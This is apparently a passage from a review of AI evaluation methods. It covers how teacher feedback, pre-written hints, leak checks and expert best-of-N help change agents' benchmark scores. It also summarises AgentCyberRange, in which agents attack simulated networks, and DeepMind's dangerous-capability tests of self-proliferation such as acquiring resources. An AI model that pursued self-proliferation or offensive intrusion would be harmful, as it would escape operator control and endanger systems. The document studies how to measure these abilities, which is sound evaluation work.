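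The unguided share averaged about half, but it varied widely between students. On Omni-MATH, it was 95% for GPT-OSS-120B and 31% for the smallest Llama model.

### Students matter more than teachers

Cupiał and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in gain between student–teacher pairs the identity of the student or the teacher alone explains. The student explained 80–96%, depending on the task set, and the teacher 1–13%. They conclude that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck.

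The percentages partly reflect what the student would have gained without a teacher. With their best teachers, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B gained 59.0 and 58.4 points on Omni-MATH. But the larger model gained 49.6 points without a teacher, so its teacher added only 9.4, while the smaller model's teacher added 33.8. The result also depends on which models took part, since the smallest Llama models hardly improved with any teacher. The choice of teacher still mattered. For a given student, final accuracy with the best and worst teachers differed by 9 to 16 points on average.

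On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than Gemma4-31B on the first try but gained less from a teacher's feedback. Averaged over all teachers, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 68.3% to 81.2%, while Gemma4-31B rose from 57.5% to 91.1%. Gemma4-31B therefore recovered 79% of the problems it had first failed, compared with 41% for GPT-OSS-120B. An evaluator who ranked the two models by their first attempts would choose the wrong one for a setting with this kind of feedback.

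Better problem solvers were also not always better teachers. In 30–41% of comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the teacher with the lower first-try score got better results. Gemma4-26B, the most successful mathematics teacher, solved only about 24% of the problems on its own first try, while GPT-OSS-120B solved about 55%. Gemma4-26B's first-try score may understate its mathematical ability, however, because unguided retries more than doubled the score.

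### When the teacher knows the answer

A student may fail because the teacher's advice is poor. To reduce this problem, *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the source of feedback the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. The students were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They had up to ten attempts at nine sets of questions, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication.

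The experiment compared three kinds of feedback:

- a bare verdict, "The answer is wrong!"
- an explanation by the student model itself, which saw the correct answer while writing it
- an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which also saw the correct answer

More detailed feedback helped. On the 2024 AIME, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than with bare verdicts. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model reached 96.5% with explanations, 10.6 points more than with bare verdicts.

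GPQA questions have only four options, so even feedback that merely marked answers right or wrong should have been enough for a perfect score. Instead, the students often returned to the same one or two options after the feedback had marked them wrong.

Scores typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy of an ideal student that acted on all the feedback it received. After ten attempts, even the best students were 15 to 25 points below that ideal on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. In a made-up form of multiplication that applied base-16 rules to ordinary numbers, no student exceeded 20%.

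The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the two versions of Claude still got wrong in four of the question sets. It attributed 63–100% of these errors to "feedback resistance", meaning that the student did not act correctly on clear and accurate advice. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. But the label covers both students that ignore good advice and students that understand it but cannot carry it out. The 100% figure is from AIME, where few problems were left to classify.

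Jiang and colleagues tested four possible explanations:

- **Confidence.** The probability that a model assigned to the words of its first answer did not predict how well it did after feedback.
- **Familiarity.** Questions about subjects with more Wikipedia page views were not consistently harder or easier to correct.
- **Length.** The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little connection with resistance.
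- **Stubborn questions.** Different models got stuck on largely different questions, so the questions themselves were not the main cause.

They also tried two remedies on two of the Llama models. Making the model's choice of words more random with each attempt helped little, because the answers became more varied but often no more correct. Adding a filter worked better. The software generated 25 answers, removed any already marked wrong and picked one of the rest at random. Scores rose but stayed below the target.

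The filter's success suggests that part of the problem was that the models didn't use the verdict. Anchoring could explain this, since the prompt contained every earlier answer, but the main experiments had no arm without those answers for comparison. The Llama models and standard Claude also ran at the least random setting, which makes repeated answers more likely.

### An interviewer with the reference solution

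A teacher that knows the solution can also choose how much of it to reveal. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) models its evaluation on a job interview. An interviewer model sees a reference solution, the student's program and any error messages, and gives hints until the rounds run out or it judges that the program meets every requirement.

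The tasks came from DevAI, a set of 55 small projects in machine learning and data science with 365 requirements in total. Some requirements depend on others. In one project, the program has to load a set of tweets, clean them, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. A requirement counts only if the program also meets its prerequisites:

score = (1/*m*) Σ *g*(*r*) × [all prerequisites of *r* are met],

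where *m* is the number of requirements, *g*(*r*) is 1 if the program meets requirement *r* and 0 otherwise, and the bracket is likewise 1 or 0. If everything in the tweet project works except loading the data, the program loses credit for cleaning, converting and training as well, and scores one out of five. A single hint about where to find the data can then raise the score to five out of five.

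The interviewer is instructed to give the smallest hint that would let the student identify one mistake, but to become more explicit if an error persists, and eventually to paste in code from the reference solution. It must always provide the code that downloads the data. In practice, one hint gave the exact name of a dataset and the function to load it with, and another gave the correct column name and explained how to convert its labels. The final score does not reflect how explicit the hints were, so a student that needed a small hint and one that needed the reference code can get the same mark.

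With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, Rontogiannis and colleagues obtained these average scores:

| Student | Without hints (%) | With hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |

Scores could fall because the interviewer, rather than the scorer, decided when to stop, and because the student had to write out the whole program each time. Rontogiannis and colleagues say GPT-3.5 struggled to remember earlier corrections and reproduce complete solutions.

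They conclude that one-shot benchmarks "severely underestimate" what models can do. The table supports this only modestly. The largest gain was 8.3 points, two of the five models got worse, and the experiment had no arm in which students retried without hints. The hints also included requests for code comments naming each requirement. A language model did the scoring, and these comments may have helped it find the relevant code without making the program better.

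All the models improved most on requirements about datasets or the software environment. A student with no internet search may not know where a recent dataset is stored. Telling the student the location supplies information missing from the task more than it makes up for weak programming skill, so a score without hints can be too low in such cases. When the interviewer pastes in reference code after repeated failures, the score with hints is too high as a measure of what the student can do alone.

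### Detecting leaked answers

Researchers use three main methods to prevent or detect leakage from a teacher.

*Masking* removes the answer before the student reads the feedback. Jiang and colleagues searched each message for the complete final answer and replaced it with "[masked]", but left the intermediate steps. Masking is easy to do and works well for exact matches. It can miss an answer written in another form, and the remaining steps may make the answer easy to recover. If a teacher explains that 34 × 27 is 34 × 20 = 680 plus 34 × 7 = 238, the student only has to add 680 and 238 to get the masked answer, 918.

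*Model judges* check whether feedback reveals too much. Cupiał and colleagues used one to check feedback to Gemma4-26B on Omni-MATH and BBEH Linguini. It flagged at most 5% of any teacher's messages, and fewer when the teacher had no access to the answer. Labiad and colleagues also used a judge to find that 0.44% of their small model's suggestions contained the answer.

Even a low leak rate per message can have a large effect on the score. A student that fails nine times receives nine messages, and if each has an independent 5% chance of containing a leak, the student has a 37% chance of receiving at least one. In a separate test with the four Gemma models, giving teachers the answers on BBEH Linguini raised final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3%. Better diagnosis may explain most of that rise, but with a leak rate of up to 5% per message, leaks could also have contributed substantially.

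Labiad and colleagues also give the rate per problem, which strengthens their result. Only 3% of problems had any flagged suggestion, so even if the larger model solved all of those problems because of a leak, leaks would explain at most 3 of the 20 points that the suggestions added.

*Answer-recovery probes* test whether someone could work out the answer from the hint without doing the task. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) used them on hints for multiple-choice questions about images. A small model used the image and question to write a hint about which visual details to examine, and a larger model read the hint before its first attempt. The small model was not given the answer, but it had been trained on hints written with access to the correct answers.

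To check whether the hints leaked the answer, the researchers trained simple classifiers to pick the right option using only the hint and the four options. Accuracy was 22–30%, compared with 25–27% using the options without the hint and 25% for guessing. None of the differences was statistically significant. A manual check of 100 hints also found no leaks.

Hou and colleagues also gave the hints to the larger models without the image, because a more capable model might detect clues that a simple classifier misses. The table shows these models' accuracy on A-OKVQA, the main benchmark.

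| Accuracy (%) | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 50.8 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Question and hint | 53.2 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| Question and image | 78.3 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Question, image and hint | 84.3 | 90.6 | 88.1 |

Without the image, the hint added 2 to 5 points, so it contained some clue to the answer. Hou and colleagues argue that this clue was too weak to explain most of the gain. Their case is good for Claude and Gemini but less clear for GPT-5 Nano, which gained 3.8 points from the hint both with and without the image. On three other benchmarks, the hint alone changed GPT-5 Nano's accuracy by about a point in either direction, while the hint with the image added 4 to 6 points. Overall, leakage is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

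### Why a clean hint can still do the decisive step

All three methods test for the final answer. On many hard tasks, however, the difficulty lies in finding the right approach, and the rest is routine. The hint "Count calendar dates, not hours" gives the agent the idea it had missed, but it contains no code and no number of nights, so masking would remove nothing from it. A judge looking for the corrected program would not find one, and a probe could not reconstruct the booking software from five words.

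Cupiał and colleagues publish a similar example from ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle tests whether the solver can infer a rule from a few examples. Gemma4-31B had correctly identified the output as a cross made of four copies of a coloured shape, but it had flipped two of the copies instead of rotating them. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the exact rotation for each arm of the cross. Gemma then worked out the dimensions and produced the correct 17-by-17 grid.

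The teacher had not been given the answer and did not state it, and the student still needed skill to apply the rule carefully. But the puzzle is meant to test whether the solver can find the rule, and the benchmark records a success by Gemma4-31B even though the teacher supplied it.

Large gains by very weak students support the same conclusion. On Codeforces, the smallest Llama model solved 1.8% of problems within ten unguided attempts and 21.3% with GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher. The teacher did not have the reference solution but could still work out an approach itself and pass it on, so the higher score reflects the pair's ability more than the student's.

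Judges can be instructed to ignore partial help. Labiad and colleagues told their judge to flag a suggestion only if it stated the final answer or an equivalent value, and to pass suggestions that gave only methods, strategies or partial set-ups. This suited their aim of checking that the small model had not simply solved the problems and copied out the answers, but the check does not measure how much of the solution the suggestions contained.

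Hou and colleagues' hints passed the manual check and the text-only probes, and the larger models still corrected 46–62% of their errors on A-OKVQA with them, compared with 6–16% on a second attempt without a hint. When the small model wrote its hint from a different image, accuracy fell to or below the level without hints. The hints therefore helped by indicating where to look in the particular image, and finding the right place to look is often the hardest part of such a question.

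To test whether an agent could have found the idea in a hint by itself, an evaluator can search the agent's fresh, unaided runs for that idea. Swapped hints, like the mismatched feedback in the placebo experiments, do not test this. If Gemma4-31B had proposed the correct rotations in some of its own attempts, the teacher would mainly have saved it time. If the idea never appeared in a large number of attempts, the evaluator should credit that step to the teacher.

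## Agent benchmarks run with and without hints

Some evaluators run the same task with different amounts of help and compare the scores to work out what the agent lacks. They write the hints in advance and put them in the first prompt. Unlike a teacher's feedback, these hints do not depend on what the agent did, so they do not indicate whether an attempt was right or wrong, and the prompt contains no failed attempt.

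For the hotel bug, the first hint level might name the file that contains the fault, and the second might add "Count calendar dates, not hours". If the success rate jumps at the first level, the agent had trouble finding the fault. If it jumps at the second, the agent had trouble diagnosing it. If it stays low at both levels, the problem is elsewhere, perhaps in writing or submitting the code. This reasoning works only if there are enough trials to rule out luck and each level adds just one thing, but in practice a hint often supplies several things at once.

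### Memphis: building lamps in a simulated Cairo

In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) built a simulation from the record of a real job. In October 2026, they put OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in charge of two people in Cairo, whom it directed by chat over five shifts. Its goal was to make as many USB desk lamps as possible on a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds, and it finished only two lamps. The simulation covers the first two shifts.

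A separate copy of Sol plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city, using a file of facts. Whatever the real workers saw is the same in all five versions of the city. The researchers drew other facts at random for each version, such as the stock of shops that nobody had visited. A lamp counts only if it lights a sheet of A4 paper on a desk, stands firmly and reaches the client by the deadline.

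The hint is a page of notes "left by a previous project manager". The first half covers local facts, including the streets where electronics shops sell the parts, the cheap cable that lets a 12-volt light run from a USB port, the electricians near those shops who can join the wires, and the scarcity of phone stands, which can hold a light. The second half lists earlier managers' mistakes, such as turning down ready-made stands at 150 to 220 pounds because the price looked high, then losing hours on supports improvised from bottles and folded paper.

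| Lamps per trial (95% interval) | Trials per condition | Without the hint | With the hint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 1.0 (0.0–2.6) | 9.2 (7.4–11.2) | 8.2 (6.6–10.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2.2 (1.3–2.9) | 4.6 (2.0–7.2) | 2.4 (0.3–4.4) |

Sol ran once in each version of the city under each condition, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran three times. Sol's gain comes from only ten trials, but it is unlikely to be luck. Sol also gained 8.4 and 8.8 lamps in two earlier rounds, on previous versions of the simulator, and in all three rounds it did better with the hint in every version of the city.

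Opus's results varied much more. Its gain was 0.0 lamps in the first round, 4.6 in the second and 2.6 in the third. Someone who ran only one round could have concluded that the hint was useless to Opus or that it more than quadrupled the number of lamps.

Because results vary this much between trials, extra attempts could also replace much of the hint's benefit. The best of Opus's three unaided trials in each version of the city averages 5.2 lamps, compared with an average of 4.6 across all its hinted trials. The best of three hinted trials averages 6.6. Nobody could rerun two days of real work and keep the best result, but the comparison shows that Opus sometimes found a good plan by itself. It delivered eight lamps in two of its 15 unaided trials.

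### Local knowledge or better judgement?

Ahmed and Khalil suggest that much of Sol's difficulty came from not knowing where to buy parts or how to organise the work. Their account of the five unaided trials only partly supports this. In two, Sol relied on ready-made USB light strips, which shops stock in small numbers, and stopped looking when the first shops sold out. In a third, it found the right parts and electrician but ordered the wiring on the second day instead of the first, and its two finished lamps were two minutes from the client's door at the deadline.

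In the other two trials, Sol made the decisive mistake in the first hour, when it refused stands that a worker had already found. In one of them, it turned down five folding stands and five clamp arms within 15 minutes, then had the workers strap lights to water bottles, which held them too low to light a page. Sol could have avoided this without knowing Cairo by comparing the price of a stand with its whole budget, as the second half of the notes recommends. Running the task with each half of the notes separately would show how much of the 8.2 lamps came from facts and how much from advice on judgement.

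The hint's advice matches Sol's errors because the researchers revised the hint twice while testing it on Sol, and the last revision added advice about mistakes Sol had made in an earlier simulator. In that simulator, 14 of Sol's 16 audited trials failed because of improvised stands. Since the hint was partly written to correct Sol's known faults, notes from an ordinary predecessor would probably have helped Sol less.

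Opus, by contrast, fell short of nine lamps in 27 trials, and in 22 of them the reason was that it had bought too few stands. It usually searched two or three districts, bought every tall stand there and never sent anyone to the districts that had more. The notes do not cover those districts, so Opus's gain of 2.4 lamps may understate how much a lack of local knowledge held it back. But some of its failures had other causes. In one hinted trial, it rejected thirteen tall folding stands as too low without asking their height. In another, it turned down a worker's offer to search a district where two shops sold suitable stands.

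The two models also ran in different scaffolds, Codex for Sol and Claude Code for Opus, so the gap between 9.2 and 4.6 lamps is poor evidence that Sol makes better use of advice.

The simulator also made the plan in the notes a little too easy. In the real attempt, technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, while the simulated technicians who did the wiring were always punctual. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that delays of 30 to 60 minutes, like those in Cairo, would have lowered Sol's result by only 0.04 lamps per hinted trial. Delays of about two hours on the day of collection would have lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 lamps, which would still leave most of the gain.

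### Testing hints separately and together

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the effects of two kinds of help in an office simulation with much smaller hints. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays a trainee who must plan an advertising campaign. The agent reads a map of where the target customers live, works out how many people each channel would reach, and chooses the channels that reach the most people within a budget. Its score is the share of checkpoints it passes.

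The researchers tried two hints. One supplied the correct population figures, which the agent otherwise had to read from the map. The other identified the task as a knapsack problem, the standard problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit.

| Score | Agent's own method | Method suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own figures | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Correct figures supplied | 0.62 | 1.00 |

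The agent scored 0.31 without hints, 0.62 with only the correct figures, 0.85 with only the method, and 1.00 with both. The value of one hint depends on whether the agent already has the other. The correct figures added 0.31 when given alone and only 0.15 when the agent already had the method. If the researchers had tested the hints only in sequence, they would have attributed 45% of the total gain to the figures if the figures came first, and 22% if the method came first. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but the number of conditions doubles with each extra hint.

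The 0.85 is also easy to misread, because the agent's plan was wrong. The agent applied the right method to its own wrong figures, so most of the checkpoints rewarded intermediate steps.

On a second task, planning a team event, GPT-4o scored 0.17 unaided and 0.72 once it had the valid dates and the data files. Neither advice on how to use the data nor a complete strategy changed that score. Fu and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle was inaccurate calculation, which more strategic advice could not fix.

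In adventure games too, a plan can fix some failures but not others. *FlashAdventure* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct subtasks for two old browser games, so that it only had to carry them out with mouse and keyboard. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, it reached every milestone in 758 turns with the subtasks, but only one milestone in 1,000 turns without them. In an escape game that depends on recognising patterns, it did not reach the first milestone even with the subtasks.

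Two games are too few to estimate how often a plan is enough. Finishing the mystery with a plan is also weak evidence that Claude can play such games, because working out what to do next is most of the challenge. The same study includes another case in which having the relevant information was not enough. GPT-4o knew about an event in a game, apparently from its training data, but still failed to perform the right action when it played.

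### AgentCyberRange: the same ladder, opposite results

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on simulated cyberattacks in isolated environments, with three levels of help. One set of tasks covers 110 weaknesses in 15 web applications. The other measures how far an agent that already has an entry point can spread through eight simulated company networks.

At level 0, the agent receives only the target's address. On the web tasks, level 1 adds the pages that contain weaknesses, and level 2 adds the type of each weakness. On the network tasks, level 1 adds a map of the network, and level 2 adds details of specific weaknesses. Each agent ran three times at each level.

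| Average success of six agents (%) | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks, best of three runs | 19.5 | 31.7 | 35.0 |
| Web tasks, average run | 10.4 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| Network tasks, best of three runs | 22.8 | 22.8 | 36.2 |
| Network tasks, average run | 14.8 | 13.9 | 23.0 |

On the web tasks, the first level of help added about 12 points and the second about 3. On the network tasks, the first added nothing and the second about 13. Here, a weakness counts as found if any of the three runs found it. Averaging the runs instead gives the same pattern with smaller gains.

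Liu and colleagues infer that finding the vulnerable pages is a major obstacle on the web tasks, and that a map alone is not enough on the network tasks. In both sets of tasks, the large gain came at the level where the agents learned where the weaknesses were, which was level 1 for the web tasks and level 2 for the network tasks. The same level number can therefore mean different things, even within one benchmark.

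The gain on the web tasks was small overall, but results also varied widely between agents. From level 1 to level 2, the best-of-three score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 30.0% to 43.6%, while that of GPT-5.5 fell from 47.3% to 43.6%. GPT-5.5 may have focused too much on the extra details at level 2. Chance is a simpler explanation, since its average score across runs rose slightly, from 32.1% to 33.0%, and many of the weaknesses that agents found appeared in only one of three runs.

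For a safety evaluator, the levels also correspond to attackers with different amounts of inside information. The best agent's average success rate on the network tasks was 31.7% at level 0 and 46.3% at level 2, which corresponds to an attacker who already knows the network's weak points.

### SciResearch-Eval: hints that change nothing

Some correct and relevant hints have no effect. In a benchmark by Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026, *SciResearch-Eval*), an agent measures how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat. It designs up to four heating experiments, fits a simulator to the results, and gives each property a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator omits some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate, so it can fit the data well and still produce wrong answers.

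At default settings, the ranges from GPT-6 Astra contained the truth 94% of the time on these tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 5.5, 56% for Sonnet 5.5 and 49% for Haiku 5.5. The researchers gave each of the three Claude models one of three hints and ran every task three times. They counted correct ranges and also used an interval score, which penalises wide ranges and, much more heavily, ranges that miss the truth.

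| Hint | Advice | Improvement in interval score (Opus, Sonnet, Haiku) | Change in correct ranges, in points (Opus, Sonnet, Haiku) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice | Check whether the data can determine each property, and look for patterns in the errors | 1.4 times, none detected, none detected | +5, −2, +3 |
| Calibration | The fitted ranges assume a correct simulator, so widen them if it may be wrong | None detected for any model | 0, −1, +1 |
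| Strategy | Find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, such as gentle heating, and rely on those data | 2.5, 1.6 and 1.8 times | +4, 0, +7 |

The calibration hint describes the models' main fault almost exactly but made no difference. It also works as a rough placebo for the strategy hint, because it shows that adding a paragraph about faulty simulators is not enough to improve the scores. Memphis has no such control, and Li and Li's experiment with random words showed that irrelevant text can sometimes raise a score considerably.

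The strategy hint summarises what Astra did. Weston and colleagues wrote it after reading Astra's transcripts on the test tasks, so it might have suited those tasks unusually well. To check this, they registered a prediction in advance and repeated the comparison on newly generated tasks. The interval scores improved by factors of 2.2, 1.7 and 1.7, close to the first result. The hint was therefore not specific to the original test tasks, but it still gave the models a strategy that a more successful model had found.

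The models mostly followed the advice. On the new tasks, the share of runs in which Opus tried a gentle heating experiment rose from 6% to 93%. Its estimates moved closer to the true value, but its ranges also narrowed, and many still missed it. The average combines different results for two kinds of missing physics. Where conductivity changed with temperature, a problem that gentle heating avoids, the share of Opus's ranges that were correct rose from 73% to 98%. Where heat escaped from the sides of the plate, the share went from 35% to 32%.

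Opus did much better without a hint when Weston and colleagues let it reason for longer, so the results above do not show that it cannot cope with most kinds of missing physics. The share of its ranges that were correct rose from 62% to 97%, and its interval score improved 28-fold. It wrote about 47,000 tokens per task at this setting, compared with 3,500 by default. Sonnet and Haiku also improved greatly with more reasoning, but an older Claude model and two open-weight models did not.

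An agent that fails despite a hint may therefore have the ability but need more computation. When a hint helps, it may supply reasoning that the agent could have done itself. Both models in the Memphis experiment ran at medium effort, so some of the advice may have supplied reasoning they could have done at higher effort. Longer reasoning would probably not have replaced all of the advice, since Sol ran at maximum effort in the real attempt and still built only two lamps in five shifts.

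### What a hinted score means

A success with a hint shows that the task is possible with the tools and budget provided, and that the scoring accepts a correct solution. This matters because an unaided score of zero can also come from a broken task, such as the 30 unreadable theorems in Li and Li's proof experiment. In Memphis, Sol delivered at least ten lamps with the hint in at least one of the three rounds for every version of the city, so its low unaided scores do not mean that the simulated shops had too few parts.

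The gain from a hint also limits how much of the failure can be due to missing the information in that hint. GPT-4o scored only 0.72 on the event-planning task even when given the dates, the data and a strategy, so the remaining 0.28 must have another cause. In Memphis, Sol lost at most about 8.2 lamps by not knowing the local facts, and probably fewer, because the same page also corrected its judgement. The limit applies only to what the hint contains. Opus might have gained much more from a page that listed the districts with tall stands.

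Sol's unaided result in Memphis is 1.0 lamp per trial. Reporting the hinted score of 9.2 as Sol's own would credit it with the predecessor's experience. The leakage checks that researchers use on teacher models would not catch this, because the page contains no finished answer. Even so, 9.2 may be closer to what an employer would see if new managers normally receive handover notes this good and the simulation is accurate. Ahmed and Khalil have no evidence yet that scores in Memphis predict results with real workers.

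None of these benchmarks measures how much help a hint contains. Memphis's single page covers about a dozen points, while Fu and colleagues' knapsack hint is one idea. The same gain is more impressive if the hint was small, but estimating the probability of unaided success from the hint's size requires a different kind of experiment.

### When the agent has to ask

In all these designs, the evaluator decides what the agent needs to know. In real work, an agent often has to notice that it lacks information. HiL-Bench, from the AI company Scale, tests this with programming tasks that leave out necessary information, such as a business rule that nobody wrote down. The agent can get the missing information by using a tool to ask a human.

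*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with full information solve 80–90% of the tasks within three attempts. With incomplete information and a tool for getting help, the best agents solve about 30%. The agents can evidently do the programming, so most of the gap comes from their failure to get the missing information.

The researchers then tested commercial coding agents in their default configurations. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks within three attempts, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Some of this software discourages the agent from asking questions once it has started writing code. The researchers added a tool for asking questions, along with detailed instructions on when and how to use it. The best version of these additions raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to 15%.

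The two agents responded to different instructions. Codex improved most when told that it had to ask questions or it would fail, and its average rose from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per run. Claude Code asked fewer questions because it tended to infer the answers from existing code, and it improved when the researchers forbade this. An evaluator who tried only one set of instructions could have seriously underestimated one of the agents.

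These instructions are static guidance because they contain no facts about any particular task. But telling an agent that it will fail unless it asks also reveals that something is missing, much as urging implies that a solution exists. The 53% therefore overstates how well Codex can judge for itself when to ask. Tasks with nothing missing would help test that judgement, because an agent that always asks would waste a person's time on them.

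The answers to the agents' questions are a different kind of help from Memphis's notes. Even a skilled programmer can't deduce an unwritten business rule, so supplying it completes the task description rather than solving part of the problem. Trinh and colleagues measured the share of an agent's questions that were relevant and the share of the missing information that it obtained. The agents left too many gaps unresolved in every configuration, which was a bigger problem than asking irrelevant questions.

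## Expert help measured in bits and milestones

An agent that fails a task ten times out of ten may be unable to do it, or it may succeed one time in twenty on average. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes two ways to estimate such small chances of success. One splits the task into stages, and the other measures how much a human expert has to help.

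### Multiplying the stages

The milestone method assumes that the agent has to pass a series of stages, or milestones, in a fixed order. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared state at each stage, as if it had already finished the earlier ones, and count how often it passes. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give the estimate in a slightly simplified form as

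P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone once the first is complete.

Suppose the agent with the hotel bug finds the faulty file in 40% of runs. Given the file, it identifies the clock changes as the cause in 5% of runs, and given the diagnosis, it delivers a working repair in 50%. Its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1%. An evaluator who made 100 full runs would have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, but 100 runs at each stage would produce about 40, 5 and 50 successes. Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, the product never varies more than an estimate from the same number of full runs.

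The prepared state can be the agent's own work from a run that passed the earlier stages, or a solution written by a person, as in the original study. A human solution may also work as a hint, because it shows the agent which approach to continue.

### Converting an expert's choices into bits

If the agent fails a stage every time, Phuong and colleagues use expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes *N* possible next actions, and software ranks them by the probability the model gave to each text. An expert then picks the first one that seems likely to make progress, and the agent carries it out. The expert writes nothing for the agent, so every idea in the run comes from the model.

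The help at each step depends on the position *i* of the chosen action:

bits = log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)).

| Position chosen | Bits of help | Implied chance without help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 1 in 12 |
| 16 | 8.09 | 1 in 272 |

The formula comes from assuming in advance that position *i* will be the right one with probability 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list and fall as *i* rises, so a choice further down the list counts as more help. The evaluator estimates the chance of unaided success by adding up the bits and raising 2 to the power of minus the total, which is the same as multiplying the chances in the last column.

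For example, if an expert guides an agent through four steps by choosing positions 1, 1, 3 and 2, the help comes to 1 + 1 + 3.58 + 2.58 = 8.17 bits. The estimated chance of unaided success is 2^−8.17, or 1 in 288.

In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about this work, Mary Phuong says the team wanted such a number because a benchmark only shows whether a model passed. The number of bits a model still needs might fall gradually from one model to the next, in which case evaluators could plot it and predict when a dangerous ability would arrive. A third measure, used as a last resort, is the probability that the model assigns to a complete human demonstration.

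### The first results

Phuong and colleagues used the methods to test for self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to maintain its own infrastructure and acquire the resources to keep running. The ten published tasks include setting up an email account, installing a model, managing a Bitcoin wallet and implementing a research paper.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, states that agents built on Gemini Pro and Ultra were not close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks tested. On "Implement paper", which has four milestones, both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

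These scores were soon out of date. In her talk, Phuong reports that results on most of the team's dangerous-capability benchmarks rose by about 20% from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro, released within about three months. A few weeks of deliberate elicitation then added roughly another 30%, which suggests that the earlier scores underestimated what the models could do.

### Checking the estimates against real success rates

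Nobody can check an estimate for a task that the agent never completes, so Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks that agents sometimes do complete, such as debugging a script, following clues through a series of folders, and working out who failed to give a Secret Santa present. Each task had two to eight milestones. They chose tasks where every stage depends on the one before, which should suit the milestone method.

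The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish, using GPT-4o on six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 on four. They also made 100 runs per milestone and three expert-guided runs with 16 options at each step. They scored the full runs twice, once strictly, requiring the right answer at every milestone in the right order, and once on the final answer alone.

| Task (success in %) | Final answer right | All milestones right | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
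|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice* | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Debug a script* | 40 | 30 | 36.4 | 5.0 |
| Marathon to the Moon* | 25 | 20 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 76 | 72 | 66.6 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa | 48 | 38 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt | 79 | 46 | 39.2 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 95 | 73 | 76.9 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci square | 29 | 27 | 24.8 | 1.7 |
| Freon volume | 91 | 58 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
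| Repeated doubling* | 96 | 96 | 95.2 | 0.4 |

*GPT-3.5; the other tasks used GPT-4o.

Under strict marking, the milestone method worked well. Its estimates averaged 44%, the measured rates averaged 46%, and only one measured rate fell outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, the measured rates averaged 58%, and seven of the ten fell outside their intervals, all on the high side. Two of the seven were outside by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs, but the misses on the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon were far too large to be due to chance.

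The expert estimates averaged 3%. The experts also misjudged the relative difficulty of the tasks, giving repeated doubling, the easiest task, a lower estimate than the hardest one.

All ten tasks were within the models' reach, but Phuong and colleagues designed the methods for successes too rare to observe, where the errors could be larger or smaller. For the rarest success in the test, with a rate of 1% under strict marking, the milestone estimate was ten times too low. However, that 1% is a very rough measurement because it comes from one success in 100 runs.

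### Why the estimates were too low

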